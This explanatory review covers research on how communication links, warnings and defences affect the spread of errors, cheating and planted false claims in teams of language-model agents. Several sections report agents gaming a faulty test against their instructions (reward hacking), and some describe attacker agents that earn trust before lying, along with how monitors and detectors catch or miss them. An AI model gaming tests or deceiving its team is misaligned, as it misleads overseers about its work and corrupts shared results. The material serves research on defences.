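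Pitre and colleagues varied team size, roles, hierarchy and access to tools, but did not separately vary the links between neighbours. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made teams more likely to suppress a correct minority answer. Letting agents retrieve documents reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. New evidence seems to have helped more than additional agents, which is consistent with little being lost when links are removed among agents that all know the same things.

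Some parts of a message also matter more than others. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) deleted one kind of content at a time from agents' messages in five systems, leaving the links in place. Performance fell significantly when they removed reasoning or checks of earlier work. Checks were rare in most systems. They appeared in 30% to 44% of messages in debates with a judge, but usually in fewer than 10% where agents shared and refined their answers. Removing a link in that second kind of team will therefore seldom lose an explicit check.

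### Where to put the strongest agent

When one agent is better than the rest, how much a missing link hurts depends on which agent it belongs to. In their sparse-debate study, Li and colleagues (a different team from the HiddenBench team) measured this with one GPT-3.5 agent among five Mistral 7B agents. The agents judged which of two chatbot dialogues was less harmful. GPT-3.5 was stronger on this task, with 66.0% accuracy alone compared with 58.2% for Mistral 7B, but weaker at judging which dialogue was more helpful.

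Both arrangements were stars with five links, so they had the same density. The team scored 67.0 ± 0.8% with the stronger agent at the hub (degree 5) and 65.8 ± 0.5% with that agent on the outside (degree 1). A vote without debate scored 64.0%, so moving the stronger agent away from the hub removed 1.2 points, or 40%, of the 3-point gain from debate.

Part of the 1.2-point drop comes from the extra round that the stronger agent's answer needs to spread from the outside. The reported accuracies are averages over all the debate rounds, so a team that reached the same final accuracy one round later would have a lower average. The drop is small in any case, about one question out of 100.

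The effect was larger in Liu and colleagues' tests on graph colouring, where each agent must choose a different colour from its neighbours. They placed two agents running a 7-billion-parameter model among agents running a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Putting the stronger agents in the best-connected positions instead of the least-connected ones reduced clashes by 1.5 in teams of eight and by 10.6 in teams of 50.

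Placing agents well requires knowing which ones are reliable. Li and colleagues' stronger model gained an extra 1.2 points from being at the hub, but a deviant agent at the hub brought Liu and colleagues' HiddenBench teams down to 8.3%.

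## Can honest warnings catch up with a false claim?

Removing a link deprives a team of a correction only if that correction would have persuaded the agent receiving it. In networks of 256 agents, honest warnings cut the spread of cheating by more than half, but they mostly failed once the system had approved a cheat. In ordinary debates, neither right nor wrong answers have a consistent advantage. Much depends on which answer more agents already hold and whether they can check it.

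### A cheat in a network of 256 agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by making the program return the wrong value the test expected.

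Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent read the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code. The other 191 agents, all running gpt-5.6-luna, could either cheat or submit correct code. In some networks the planted honest agents stayed silent, and in others they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

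When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they sent warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cases, because only six of the 191 agents (about 3%) were its neighbours, yet 11% cheated in the first round. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Silent honest neighbours may therefore have encouraged some cheating by showing that honest code would not pass. Cutting off the planted cheater would have prevented only some of the cheating.

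These results also come from a single programming problem, and on a second one no agent cheated in any round. Vaid counts each agent once per round, and the total of 3,055 corresponds to four of the 12 networks, so the spread occurred in the other eight.

Every agent had six neighbours in every network, so the experiment tested how links were arranged, not what removing them would do. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, but the study had little power to detect such a difference. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of what Banerjee and Moghaddas found for borderline weather forecasts, which spread further in clustered networks. Their agents needed several endorsements to accept a forecast, whereas in Vaid's team experiments one approved cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate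 from 44% to 96%. When a single example is this persuasive, repeating it within a cluster adds little, while a link to a distant agent can reach one that has not yet seen it.

### One warning, two warnings and a warning that comes too late

Vaid also tested warnings in small teams, where each agent read a record of its teammates' code and, in some conditions, a team chat. An honest agent posted a warning in the chat, naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating.

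| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat with no label, no warning | 76% (61 of 80) |
| A cheat with no label, one warning | 15% (12 of 80) |
| A cheat with no label, two warnings | 2.5% (2 of 80) |
| A cheat labelled as accepted, one warning | 82% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the same warning left only 20% cheating when the cheat had no label. The system automatically labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so the label didn't show whether the code was a cheat.

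Warnings influenced agents more than the cheater's messages did. In another test without labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated when nobody commented, and 53 of 84 did when the cheater recommended its approach in the chat. An honest warning reduced the number to 18. The cheater's working code seems to have persuaded agents without any argument for it.

Once the label was in place, corrections had limited effects. When an honest agent's note appeared above its own code in the record, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance had a larger effect, reducing cheating from 96% to 68%. Seeing an accepted cheat also had a lasting influence. On a new problem with an empty record, agents that had seen one cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty.

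A delayed warning can be much less useful than an early one. In a sparse network, a warning may need several rounds to reach an agent. If the system approves work after every round and posts the result where everyone can read it, the approval may reach the agent before the warning does.

All the network and warning results above are for gpt-5.6-luna, and other models reacted differently to an accepted cheat. Seeing one raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A team of such agents would have had no cheating to contain. This ranking of models may not hold in general, though. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

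These experiments measure rule-breaking, not belief in a false statement. The cheat worked where honest code failed, and a warning gave agents a reason not to use it. In a debate about facts, an agent gains nothing by adopting a false answer, but a correction has to show that the answer is false. The rates could therefore be higher or lower in such a debate.

### When more neighbours bring more warnings

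Vaid's team results can illustrate how warnings change the case for removing links. Suppose every agent has k neighbours and one of them is a deviant agent that cheats. Each agent that reads the cheat also reads k − 1 honest agents, and each of those warns it with probability w, independently of the others. Let P₀, P₁ and P₂ be the chances of receiving no warning, one warning, and two or more. The expected number of agents that adopt the cheat in the first round is then

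k × (0.7625 P₀ + 0.15 P₁ + 0.025 P₂)

where the three rates are 61/80, 12/80 and 2/80.

| Chance that each honest neighbour warns, w | Expected adopters with two neighbours each | Expected adopters with five neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 3.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Without warnings, the sparser network has 60% fewer adopters because fewer agents read the cheat. But each of its agents has only one honest neighbour, so when w = 0.5, half of them receive no warning. When agents have five neighbours, four of them honest, the chance of receiving no warning is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The sparser network contains the cheat better only when w is below about 0.33.

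A quarter of the agents in Vaid's large networks were planted honest agents. If they all warned and nobody else did, w would be about 0.25, and the expected numbers would be 1.22 with two neighbours and 1.56 with five. The sparser network would still do slightly better.

The result changes again if the system has already accepted the cheat. If every honest neighbour sends a warning, each exposed agent in a network with two neighbours per agent receives one warning, and 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 agents adopt the cheat. With five neighbours, each exposed agent receives four warnings, and the denser network does better only if these reduce the adoption rate below 33%. Vaid tested multiple warnings only on unlabelled cheats, so it isn't clear whether four warnings could reduce adoption that far.

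These numbers are only an illustration. The adoption rates come from agents reading six teammates, and an agent reading only two might respond differently. The calculation also stops after one round and assumes that honest agents are equally likely to warn in both networks. Still, it includes the effect of those warnings. In Niu and colleagues' spread model, agents that reject a claim send no messages, so extra links can never slow its spread.

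### Do debates create more errors than they correct?

In ordinary debates, honest agents can spread mistakes as well as corrections. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested teams of three agents using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports the same pattern for ordinary debate on MMLU, where 14.85% of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.11% from wrong to right.

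These counts do not show that wrong answers are more persuasive. In the MMLU test, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than four to one before the debate (81.7% were right). Debate changed 18.2% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected 33.3% of the wrong ones.

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) tracked the majority answer in teams of three copies of the same model. They are not the team behind the original sparse-debate study. The next table includes some of their MMLU-Pro results.

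| Debate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers, *HCP-MAD* | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Majority of three, GLM-4.6 | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Majority of three, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Majority of three, Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Majority of three, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4% | 12.2% |

In most of these debates, a wrong answer was more likely to become right than a right answer was to become wrong. GLM-4.6 still lost six right answers and corrected only five wrong ones, because its majority had started out right on 152 of 200 questions. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the half-point drop in accuracy hid almost all of them.

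Li and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if teams had kept their first majority answer, which is equivalent to removing every link and voting immediately. In 6,525 debates among open models, this would have prevented 251 right majorities from becoming wrong but also prevented 804 corrections, reducing accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

Some of those 804 cases were probably not true corrections. When three agents gave three different answers, the researchers broke the tie alphabetically, so a debate could appear to correct a majority that had never existed. In later tests, which counted tied teams as undecided, debate gave low-effort gpt-oss-20b 81 more right answers on 2,000 questions. Overturned majorities accounted for only 35 of these (78 corrections minus 43 losses), and the other 46 were the net gain from teams that had been tied. Communication can therefore help a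 small team by settling ties, even when it rarely overturns a majority.

### Equal pressure in both directions

Natural debates do not fairly compare how easily agents are corrected and misled, because an agent with a wrong answer usually has more right peers than an agent with a right answer has wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) controlled for this by showing four open models the answers of six scripted peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one.

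The 11-point difference between the final rates is a better measure of the asymmetry than the larger difference Qu and colleagues describe. They compare each rate with that of a mixed group. Relative to that group, unanimous wrong peers increased harmful changes by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers increased helpful changes by 18.8. But the mixed group already favoured the right answer, because three of its peers gave that answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Switching to six wrong peers was therefore a bigger change than switching to six right ones.

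Even that difference may not come from persuasion alone, because the questions that models had missed were probably harder and the peers gave no reasons that could have helped a model solve them.

The models also differed widely. Unanimous peers changed 95.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, compared with 18.4% and 5.0% for Gemma-2-9B. Laustsen and Petersen (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open models in pairs and found that the size of a change depended more on how easily the listener was swayed than on how persuasive the speaker was. Choosing agents that resist false claims may therefore also mean choosing agents that resist corrections. Removing a link to such agents matters less, both for containing false claims and for blocking corrections.

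### A correction against a majority

A correction is much less likely to succeed when most of the team already disagrees with it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents facing a wrong majority reached the right answer 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 3.6% with the weaker Flash-Lite. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers did not make them do so less often.

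*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, comparing debate among three agents with a control in which each agent reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds. After three rounds, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear gain for Llama. Compared with the control, debate also raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

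Reading other agents' answers often strengthened agreement on a wrong answer. When the first majority was wrong, all three agents ended the debate supporting its answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in the control.

Batra and colleagues also measured how much independent judgement remained. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

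3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. The result is three if their errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions that had initially divided the agents, this number fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after 12 rounds of debate. In the control, it remained between 1.70 and 2.10.

Once every agent on a team accepts an error, none is left to correct it. Slower communication could therefore help corrections, because an agent that has not yet heard the majority may keep its right answer long enough to share it. But the delay helps only if other agents then accept that answer. Batra and colleagues studied fully connected teams, so their results do not show how often this would happen in a sparse network.

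### What makes a correction effective

Agents are better at recognising corrections when they can check them. Wynn and colleagues compared ten teams on three benchmarks. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten on common-sense questions and for seven on MMLU, but for only four on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The largest fall was 12 points on MMLU, in a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents.

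*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found much larger gains on logic puzzles. Agents had to work out which characters always told the truth, which always lied and which could do either. Mixed teams of three solved 17.3% of four-character puzzles before the debate and 69.3% afterwards. With eight characters, they improved from 3.3% to 36.0%. A stronger model broke some ties, but the agents' own average accuracy on the smaller puzzles also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1%. The experiment had no control in which agents reconsidered the puzzle alone, so part of the gain may come from working through it again.

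Giving reasons makes a message more influential, whether it is right or wrong. Batra and colleagues measured separately how far a peer's reasoning and its final answer moved Qwen towards the peer's choice. The reasoning had more than twice the effect (1.31 compared with 0.59 on a log-odds scale). *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identified 487 cases on MMLU-Pro in which agents adopted a peer's answer after reading its reasoning, but not after seeing the answer alone or reflecting on their own. Slightly more of these changes were from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146), and the other 175 were from one wrong answer to another.

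Specific corrections work better than general caution. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, one agent passed a draft answer to another that had its own evidence. Showing the second agent exactly where the error was in the draft helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. Vaid's warnings identified both the faulty test and the rule, which may be part of why they worked so well.

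Gong and colleagues also tested the effect of removing that single link. Across three benchmarks, removing the first agent's message raised the second agent's accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 points when the first agent was wrong, but lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points when the first agent was right. Removing every message did more harm than good in this test. In the study's main comparison, which covered five benchmarks and five receiving models, the benefits and harms nearly cancelled out, at −0.6 points on average. Wrong messages in that comparison overrode 11.1% of the answers that the second agent could get right by itself, and up to 32% for some combinations of model and benchmark.

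When an agent reads several messages, their variety affects how often they mislead it much more than how often they correct it. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), seven messages corrected more than 99% of an agent's wrong answers, whether the messages were identical, rephrased or based on different evidence. Seven identical messages turned 6.25% of right answers wrong, compared with 73.19% for rephrased messages and 95.14% for messages with different evidence. A deviant agent's claim may therefore become more dangerous when other agents add their own arguments for it than when they merely repeat it.

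### Correcting the deviant agent itself

Honest agents can sometimes protect one another and also change the deviant agent's answers. In one experiment, *NetSafe* tested six agents that judged whether statements were biased, one of which was told to defend prejudiced stereotypes. That agent's accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% during the debate on the complete graph, but never exceeded 10.9% in the binary tree.

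Because the honest agents were almost always right, nearly every message the deviant agent read contradicted it. It read five such messages per round on the complete graph, but only two when it was at the top of the tree. Removing links can therefore reduce both the deviant agent's influence on other agents and the correction it receives from them.

The effect was limited even on the complete graph, where the deviant agent was still wrong about more than three-quarters of the statements. Unlike an agent that has simply made a mistake, it had instructions to defend its position. An agent deliberately deceiving the team could ignore every objection, and its extra links would then only give the false claim more readers.

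## Can a team block false claims and still let corrections through?

In principle, a team can do both if each agent has enough neighbours to outvote its own mistakes but too few for a false claim to keep spreading. There may be no number of neighbours that meets both conditions, especially if agents tend to make the same mistakes. Other methods treat some agents or messages differently from others, and some have worked well against planted attackers. But these methods all depend on judging who is reliable, and few of the studies measure how often they silence an honest agent.

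### One limit for every agent

Niu and colleagues derive a minimum and a maximum number of neighbours, then work out when any number satisfies both.

The minimum comes from the same one-round majority vote as in the earlier yes-or-no example, but here every agent is honest and independently right with probability p. The designer picks a target accuracy, and k* is the smallest number of neighbours an agent needs to reach it. If p = 0.65 and the target is 90%, k* is 16, because an agent is right 90.1% of the time with 16 neighbours and 88.7% of the time with 14 or 15.

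The maximum comes from the early-spread factor, R = qtk, which must stay below 1 for a false claim to die out early. A suitable network can therefore exist only if

k* < 1/(qt)

A team cannot avoid this condition by using hubs. If every agent has at least k* neighbours, R is at least qtk*, and R is lowest when every agent has exactly k* neighbours.

With 32 agents and an exposure per link of t = 0.12, the result depends on how readily agents adopt the claim:

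| Chance of adoption, q | Fewest neighbours for 90% accuracy | Most neighbours with R below 1 | Suitable number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 31 (complete graph) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12 | None |

The range disappears once q reaches about 0.52. At q = 2/3, though, a team with 12 neighbours per agent would still reach 87.1% accuracy, three points below the target.

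More accurate agents would also solve the problem. If the agents' own accuracy, p, rises from 0.65 to 0.70, k* falls from 16 to 8, and any number from 8 to 12 becomes suitable at q = 2/3. If p falls to 0.60, even the complete graph reaches only 87.2%. A small change in p can therefore matter more than any choice of network.

The maximum assumes that every link carries the claim at full strength. Under a fixed sender budget, R is the same for every number of neighbours, so there is no maximum. Niu and colleagues have also not tested the two limits together, since they simulated outbreaks without voting and studied voting without a false claim.

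### When agents make the same mistakes

Niu and colleagues note that shared errors could change the minimum. Suppose a fifth of the questions contain a trap. Each agent has a 25% chance of being right on those questions and a 75% chance on the rest, so it is still right 65% of the time overall. The next table compares this case with one in which the agents make mistakes independently.

| Neighbours | Accuracy with independent mistakes | Accuracy with shared traps |
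|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| 8 | 82.8% | 77.1% |
| 16 | 90.1% | 79.3% |
| 31 | 95.8% | 79.9% |

When agents share traps, no number of neighbours can bring accuracy above 80%, because a larger vote makes agents more likely to fail on the trap questions. The team therefore cannot reach the 90% target, however well it contains false claims. But cutting each agent from 31 neighbours to 8 lowers accuracy by less than 3 points when agents share traps, compared with 13 points when their mistakes are independent.

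*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general form of the formula that Batra and colleagues used for three agents. If the correlation between agents' correctness is ρ, n agents are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. In the trap example, ρ is about 0.18, so 17 agents are worth about 4.5 independent voters, and no number of agents is worth more than 5.7. This formula describes how much the share of right votes varies, not how often the majority is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the variance of that share never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. If shared mistakes never push agents below 50% on any question, a large enough vote still finds the right answer, only more slowly.

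Language models seem to share many mistakes, even when they come from different developers. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have raised this to about 91% if their errors had been independent. The gain was only 1 percentage point because their errors were correlated, with coefficients from 0.53 to 0.69. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes from 28 models on yes-or-no questions. Their statistical model fitted much better when it allowed for shared errors (R² = 0.967) than when it assumed independence (0.840).

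Larger groups can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An equal vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

Copies of one model probably share even more mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which taking the median of 30 attempts by the same model helped weak models greatly but did nothing for the strongest. The paper also cites evidence that more capable models have more correlated errors, so better agents may gain less from additional neighbours than they would if their errors were independent.

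### Choosing links before the debate

If a few agents know something the rest do not, a team might do better by giving those agents more links. Shen and colleagues designed EIB-Learner to do this before any agent writes anything.

EIB-Learner starts from the question and a description of each agent's role. Two graph neural networks, which are programs that combine each agent's data with its neighbours', process this information. One treats the team as a chain, to model how to contain errors, and the other as a complete graph, to model how insights spread. Each produces a score from 0 to 1 for every pair of agents. A third program uses the question to choose a weight w, and the method then draws the links at random using

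chance of a link = w × complete-graph score + (1 − w) × chain score

Training on 40 or 60 questions favours networks that lead to right answers. It doesn't label agents as accurate or error-prone, so any such judgement is implicit in the scores.

With GPT-4o agents and no deviant, EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 87.5% for standard debate and 90.0% for G-Designer, an earlier method that also learns links. On three of the benchmarks, removing EIB-Learner's complete-graph part lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing its chain part lowered it by 1.8 points. Spreading insights therefore seems to have mattered more than containing errors in these honest teams. An adversarial prompt to one agent lowered accuracy by as much as 11.8% in chains and trees, but by only 1.24% with EIB-Learner.

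However, EIB-Learner never uses the agents' answers. If an agent starts asserting something false while its role description stays the same, its chances of getting links don't change. The method also has little information for telling agents apart when they are all copies of one model in the same role.

### Choosing links during the debate

DySCo, the method that Gou and Liu propose, chooses links again in every round. Each agent scores every peer it could read, using these default weights:

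score = 0.30 × trust + 0.20 × confidence + 0.25 × disagreement + 0.15 × relevance − 0.10 × cost

Each peer's score depends on its past reliability (trust), its own estimate of its confidence, and the length of its message. An agent reads the peers with the highest scores. The final vote gives more weight to trusted and confident agents.

Gou and Liu tested six GPT-3.5 agents on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, covering mathematics, logic and common sense:

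| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | LogiQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 82.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Ring | 80.1 | 74.3 | 82.0 |
| Two random peers | 80.5 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Two peers chosen by trust alone | 81.8 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| DySCo, two peers | 84.3 | 78.5 | 85.4 |

DySCo used about 70% fewer tokens than the complete graph. Part of its lead may come from the weighted vote rather than the links. On GSM8K, accuracy fell to 81.5% without trust weights and to 82.1% without the disagreement term.

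These teams had no deviant agent, but judging by the scoring rule, one could do considerable harm. Suppose five honest agents choose option A, a deviant agent chooses B, and all six are otherwise equal. Each honest agent gives only the deviant a bonus of 0.25 for disagreeing. All five therefore read the deviant, which supplies half of what each one reads. On a ring, only two agents would read it. The bonus would be cancelled only if the deviant's trust score were more than 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 below its peers' on a scale from 0 to 1.

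The same rule helps a lone agent with the right answer, since everyone reads its correction at once. What happens next depends on trust, which DySCo updates using a verifier's score, with weight v, and the agent's agreement with the majority, with weight 1 − v. If the verifier is perfect and only one agent is right, that agent scores v in the update and each member of the wrong majority scores 1 − v, so the right agent gains more trust only if v is above one half. With a weak verifier, a wrong majority can remain trusted.

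Gou and Liu acknowledge that minority reasoning may become less visible over time. They suggest adding occasional exploratory links or human review.

### Trust based on known answers

A team's owner can avoid relying on the majority by testing agents on questions with known answers. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* evaluates a "warm-up" version in which each agent answers ten such questions alone and receives a trust weight equal to the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets eight right receives 0.8² = 0.64. The system keeps every link between agents, but it prints these weights beside their messages and instructs the agents reading them to follow the most trusted peers instead of the majority.

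The next table shows how often an attacker turned honest agents' right answers into wrong ones. It includes only questions for which every honest agent's final answer was right when there was no attacker. The results are averages across two benchmarks and two network shapes, stars and complete graphs. In the last two columns, the attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly before it starts to lie.

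| Honest answers turned wrong | No trust weights | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker earns trust first | Warm-up plus later checks, same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Warm-up worked well against an attacker that lied from the start, but it was worse than no defence against one that earned trust first. Later checks on a random 20% of questions corrected much of this weakness. Even with these checks, the attacker that earned trust first changed 22% of the answers, averaged over the five models, which is the same share as an ordinary attacker changed when it faced no defence.

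Trust weights also help only when agents have someone else to read. In the study's mathematical model, an agent's final opinion mixes its original belief with its neighbours' opinions, weighted by trust. Suppose six agents give equal weight to their own beliefs and to their peers. On a complete graph, lowering the attacker's weight from 0.20 to 0.05 reduces its share of the team's average opinion from 31% to 21%. Of those 21 points, 17 are the attacker's own opinion, which is one of the six being averaged. If the attacker is the hub of a star, its share is 58% whatever its trust weight, because the other agents have no one else to read. Removing too many links can therefore make this defence useless.

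Ten questions are also too few to judge an honest agent reliably. An agent with a true accuracy of 80% has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which would reduce its weight to 0.36 or lower. In a team with five such agents, there is a 47% chance that at least one scores that low, if their results are independent.

### Removing or repairing suspect agents

A stricter defence looks for deviant agents and cuts them off. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, do this by tracing the influence of each agent's messages backwards from the team's answer. A separate language model gives each message +1 if the reader adopted its view, −1 if the reader contradicted it and 0 if it had little effect. An agent in the last round scores +1 if its answer matches the team's and −1 if it does not. In earlier rounds, the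 score is

score of i = average over i's readers of (message score × reader's score)

The method averages these scores over the rounds. It deletes an agent's messages if that agent's average differs from the other agents' averages by a mean of at least 1.5.

On MMLU questions, five GPT-4o agents discussing as equals averaged 89% accuracy with no attacker, 76% with one, and 86% with an attacker and this defence. The defence identified attackers 91% of the time. In another test with no attacker, accuracy was 89% with the defence and 90% without it.

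But the rule doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose four of five agents keep giving the same wrong answer and one keeps giving the right one. Every reader contradicts the right agent, so it scores −1 while the others score +1. That difference of 2 is above the threshold of 1.5, so the method cuts the right agent off. A deviant agent that had convinced nobody would get the same score. In a three-to-two split, both members of the minority reach the threshold exactly.

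Deleting a deviant agent's messages may also come too late if other agents have already adopted its claim. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that, after three rounds, the success rate of attacks on agents' tools was 30 percentage points higher when the defence dealt only with the original attackers than when it also dealt with the agents they had persuaded.

INFA-GUARD is a detector that learns from labelled attacks. It uses agents' replies and messages to estimate whether each agent is an attacker or an honest agent persuaded of a false claim. It also uses the network's connections, since a persuaded agent should have an attacker or another persuaded agent as a neighbour. INFA-GUARD keeps the network intact by replacing suspected attackers with copies of an agent it considers honest and using a language model to rewrite the replies of agents it considers persuaded.

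| Accuracy of the majority vote under attack, GPT-4o-mini agents | Common sense (CSQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.7% | 60.0% | 81.7% |
| AgentXposed-Kick, which expels suspects | 51.7% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| G-Safeguard, which cuts suspects' links | 68.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| INFA-GUARD | 76.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Some of INFA-GUARD's advantage may come from asking a better model for the answer. INFA-GUARD rewrites replies with GPT-4o, which is stronger than the agents and is instructed to give the correct answer.

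Teams that expelled suspects were less accurate on GSM8K than teams with no defence. Expelling honest agents could explain this, but the study does not report which agents the method expelled. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) also found that teams completed fewer tasks when defences isolated agents (83%) than when a method corrected a suspect's internal activity and kept it in the team (97%). Correcting suspects also reduced the attack success rate to 3%.

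### How often is the dissenter right?

An honest agent that disagrees with everyone can look much like a deviant agent. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), 39.1% of three-agent cases ended in a two-to-one split, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits. Ignoring the dissenter is therefore usually correct, but it loses the right answer in about 10% of all cases.

It is difficult to tell dissenters who are right from those who are wrong. *Minority Sentinel* trained a classifier on features of the debate to decide when to overturn the majority. The classifier overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 right ones, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points, out of a possible gain of 10. A language-model judge given the same job lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

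Most studies of these defences don't count honest agents that lose influence by mistake. Wu and colleagues come closest by testing accuracy with no attacker, but accuracy can miss this error, because the team's answer stays the same if a method silences a dissenter that could never have persuaded the majority. INFA-GUARD has a step for clearing agents it wrongly suspects, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often it makes this mistake or how it affects teams with no attacker.

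*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measures false alarms for messages rather than agents. Its monitor, a 12-billion-parameter model, detected about five in six attacks and flagged about one in nine harmless messages. In a team of six agents with one deviant, where each agent sends one message per round, the monitor would flag about eight of the ten deviant messages and six of the 50 honest ones over ten rounds, so roughly 40% of its alarms would be false. If one alarm were enough to cut off an agent and false alarms were independent, the team would lose about 30% of its honest agents within three rounds.

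A false alarm about an honest agent does less harm if the response is mild. An agent with a low trust weight can still make its case, and a further check may clear it. Deleting its messages prevents the other agents from finding out that it was right.

### Separate channels for answers and warnings

A team could also use different networks for different messages. Agents could exchange answers on a ring but send warnings to everyone, so that false answers would reach few agents directly and warnings would reach them all directly. None of the experiments described here tests this arrangement. The nearest design is in *Sentinel Agents*, where monitors send alerts to a coordinator instead of to all the agents.

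To show what such a design might achieve, the next table applies the earlier calculation from Vaid's results on cheating to a team of one cheating agent and five honest ones. Each honest agent that can warn does so with probability 0.3. The calculation assumes that warnings arrive before agents decide what to do.

| Expected number of honest agents that adopt the cheat | Any honest agent can warn | Only agents that have read the cheat can warn |
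|---|---|---|
| Ring for work and warnings | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Ring for work, warnings to everyone | 0.51 | 1.16 |
| Complete graph for both | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Sending warnings to everyone helps even if agents can warn only about cheats they have read, but it helps much more if they can also warn about cheats they have not read. They could give such a warning about a faulty test that everyone can see, but not about a false claim that only two agents have encountered.

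The main danger is that a deviant agent could also use the warning channel. On a ring, its false answer reaches two agents directly, but a false warning against the right answer would reach all five. Requiring agents to point to a specific, checkable error in each warning would limit this risk. But agents may need an outside source to check a fact they can only recall.
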